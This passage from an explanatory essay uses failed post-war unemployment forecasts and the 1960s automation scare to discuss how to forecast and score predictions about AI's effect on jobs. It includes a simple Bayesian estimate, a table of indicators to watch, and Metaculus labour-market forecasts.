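Christ tried adding money to Klein's consumption equation. At the start of 1946, Americans' cash and bank deposits could buy about twice as much as at any time between 1921 and 1939. The new equation's error for 1948 was almost half as large as Klein's, but the equation still failed Christ's test. Households were spending heavily in 1947 and 1948 even though the buying power of their cash and deposits was falling, so money can't fully explain their spending.

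Forecasters of AI and jobs should therefore look at savings and debts without expecting them to explain everything. Two office workers who lose the same salary may behave very differently if one owns a house outright and the other has a large mortgage and two months' savings. National totals don't show this difference. Christ suspected that an extra dollar raised spending less in a rich household than in a poor one, but he had no yearly figures on who held the money. Forecasters today could at least estimate how long workers in the occupations most exposed to AI could pay their bills without a paycheck.

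### Publish forecasts that people can score

Sapir wanted economists to publish dated forecasts, with notes on their methods, and to study the results together. Klein had kept his 1945 forecast to himself, so nobody could use it at the time or check it in public afterward. Mordecai Ezekiel, an economist who commented on Hagen's paper, compared the records of past forecasts. Forecasts of general business conditions had been right about half the time, no better than a coin toss, while the Department of Agriculture's forecasts for individual crops and livestock had been right about the direction of change 80 to 90 percent of the time. That is a reason to forecast call center jobs or junior programming jobs separately before forecasting national unemployment.

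Some researchers are now building this kind of record. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Tournament* has 93 questions about jobs, pay, education and the use of AI. It will pay its forecasting prizes in 2031 and 2036, but some of the questions cover 2027. When the hub began, Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* compared its median forecast, a fall in employment of about 3 percent by 2035, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3 percent growth. Those forecasts are far enough apart that the outcome may well show which was better. AI systems now make forecasts too, and *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for how well language models predict changes in the demand for jobs.

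Anyone who scores a forecast should compare it with a naive rule such as "no change", as Christ did. Unemployment has hardly changed since Amodei made his forecast in May 2025, so that rule has been very hard to beat. But it will always miss the start of a slump, which is what people most want forecasters to predict.

### How much does one failed warning prove?

A simple calculation shows how far the failure of 1945 should change anyone's mind about warnings of mass unemployment. Suppose someone begins with no idea how often such warnings come true and treats every frequency from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The best estimate after seeing some cases is then:

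Estimate = (1 + warnings that came true) / (2 + warnings counted)

With no cases, the estimate is 1/2, and after one failure it is 1/3. But 1945 is only partly comparable to AI. If it counts as 0.3 of a case, the estimate is 1/2.3, or 0.43.

The choice of 0.3 and the starting point are both judgments. Someone who already thought that 20 percent of such warnings come true, and held that view as firmly as if they had seen ten cases, would lower their estimate only to 18 percent (2/11). The pessimists of 1945 were all forecasting the same event, so their forecasts count as one failure, however many there were.

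Even a 1 in 3 chance of mass unemployment would be frightening. The calculation also ignores everything known about AI, so it is only a starting point for a forecast.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans had another long scare about technology and jobs after the war. A 1946 Fortune cover story predicted that the factory worker would soon be obsolete, according to an article on the history site Bunk. By 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose work on self-controlling machines had helped make automation possible, was trying to alert business and labor leaders to its dangers. Others warned that "electronic brains" would replace clerks and accountants.

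In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson appointed a 14-member commission on automation. It recommended a basic income for all families, two years of free public education beyond high school, and a guarantee of full employment. The government shelved these proposals, so they can't explain why mass unemployment never came. Unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969. A large tax cut and the Vietnam War helped lower it, so the decade is a weaker test of whether automation causes mass unemployment than it seems.

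The 1960s scare is in one way closer to today's worries about AI than the 1945 forecasts are, because people feared that machines would do their work. If the 1960s count as 0.6 of a comparable case and 1945 as 0.3, the estimate falls to 1/2.9, or 0.34. That is still far from showing that such warnings are always wrong.

The failed warnings that people remember are also a poor sample of forecasts. A failed prediction of eight million unemployed by spring makes a good story. Failed reassurances seldom appear in the same lists, though economists' confidence that factory workers would cope with Chinese imports was a damaging one. A list of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. To learn that, someone would have to collect both calm and alarming forecasts before knowing how they turned out.

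It can also be hard to tell whether a warning with no deadline failed. The Fortune story was wrong that factory workers would "soon" be obsolete, but manufacturing now provides a far smaller share of American jobs than it did in 1946. Someone who ignored the word "soon" might score the story as partly right, though trade explains part of the decline.

### Signs to watch

Several figures would show early on whether AI's effect on jobs was turning out like 1946 or worse.

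| What to watch | More like 1946 | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings when layoffs rise | Stay high | Fall at the same time |
| People who lost jobs a year ago | Nearly all working, few still looking | Many still looking, or no longer looking |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs | Steady | Falling, even if unemployment is flat |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Gap with other young workers stops growing | Gap keeps growing and older workers fall behind too |
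| Household saving | Stays low | Rises as people fear for their jobs |
| Workers' share of national income | Steady | Falling |

Job openings are probably the most useful of these measures early on. If employers still have plenty of vacancies while occupations exposed to AI shrink, the problem is mostly moving workers into other jobs, and training and advance notice of layoffs can help. If vacancies fall too, training would mostly decide who gets the few jobs available. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs responds more slowly but is harder to misread than the unemployment rate.

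Metaculus tracks several related figures. The table gives its median forecasts on December 5, 2026, with the middle half of the range in brackets.

| Forecast | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment compared with 2025 | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 9.5% (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5% (7.9 to 13.6) |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 2.8% (1.5 to 4.9) | 3.9% (2.2 to 7.0) |
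| Workers' share of national income | 57.8% (53.4 to 60.7) | 55.7% (51.0 to 60.3) |
| Average weekly hours | 38.0 (36.3 to 39.9) | 36.5 (31.6 to 38.8) |

The medians imply gradual pressure on workers, especially young ones, rather than the sudden unemployment people feared in 1945. Shorter hours would ease that pressure, as they did in 1946. If the average week fell from 38 hours to 36.5, employers would need about 4 percent more people to work the same total hours.

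Metaculus also asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on standard tests. The median forecast for 2035 in that case is 0.7 percent above the 2025 level, which is about 3 percentage points, or nearly 5 million jobs, higher than the main forecast. This gap is a rough measure of how much forecasters expect further progress in AI to reduce employment, because 48 people answered the conditional question and 61 answered the main one.

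These are small groups, and the forecasters can read one another's comments, so they could all make the same mistake, as the agencies did in 1945. Metaculus reports that its forecasts have been well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. But it warns that its questions about jobs concern a more distant future than most of the questions behind that record.
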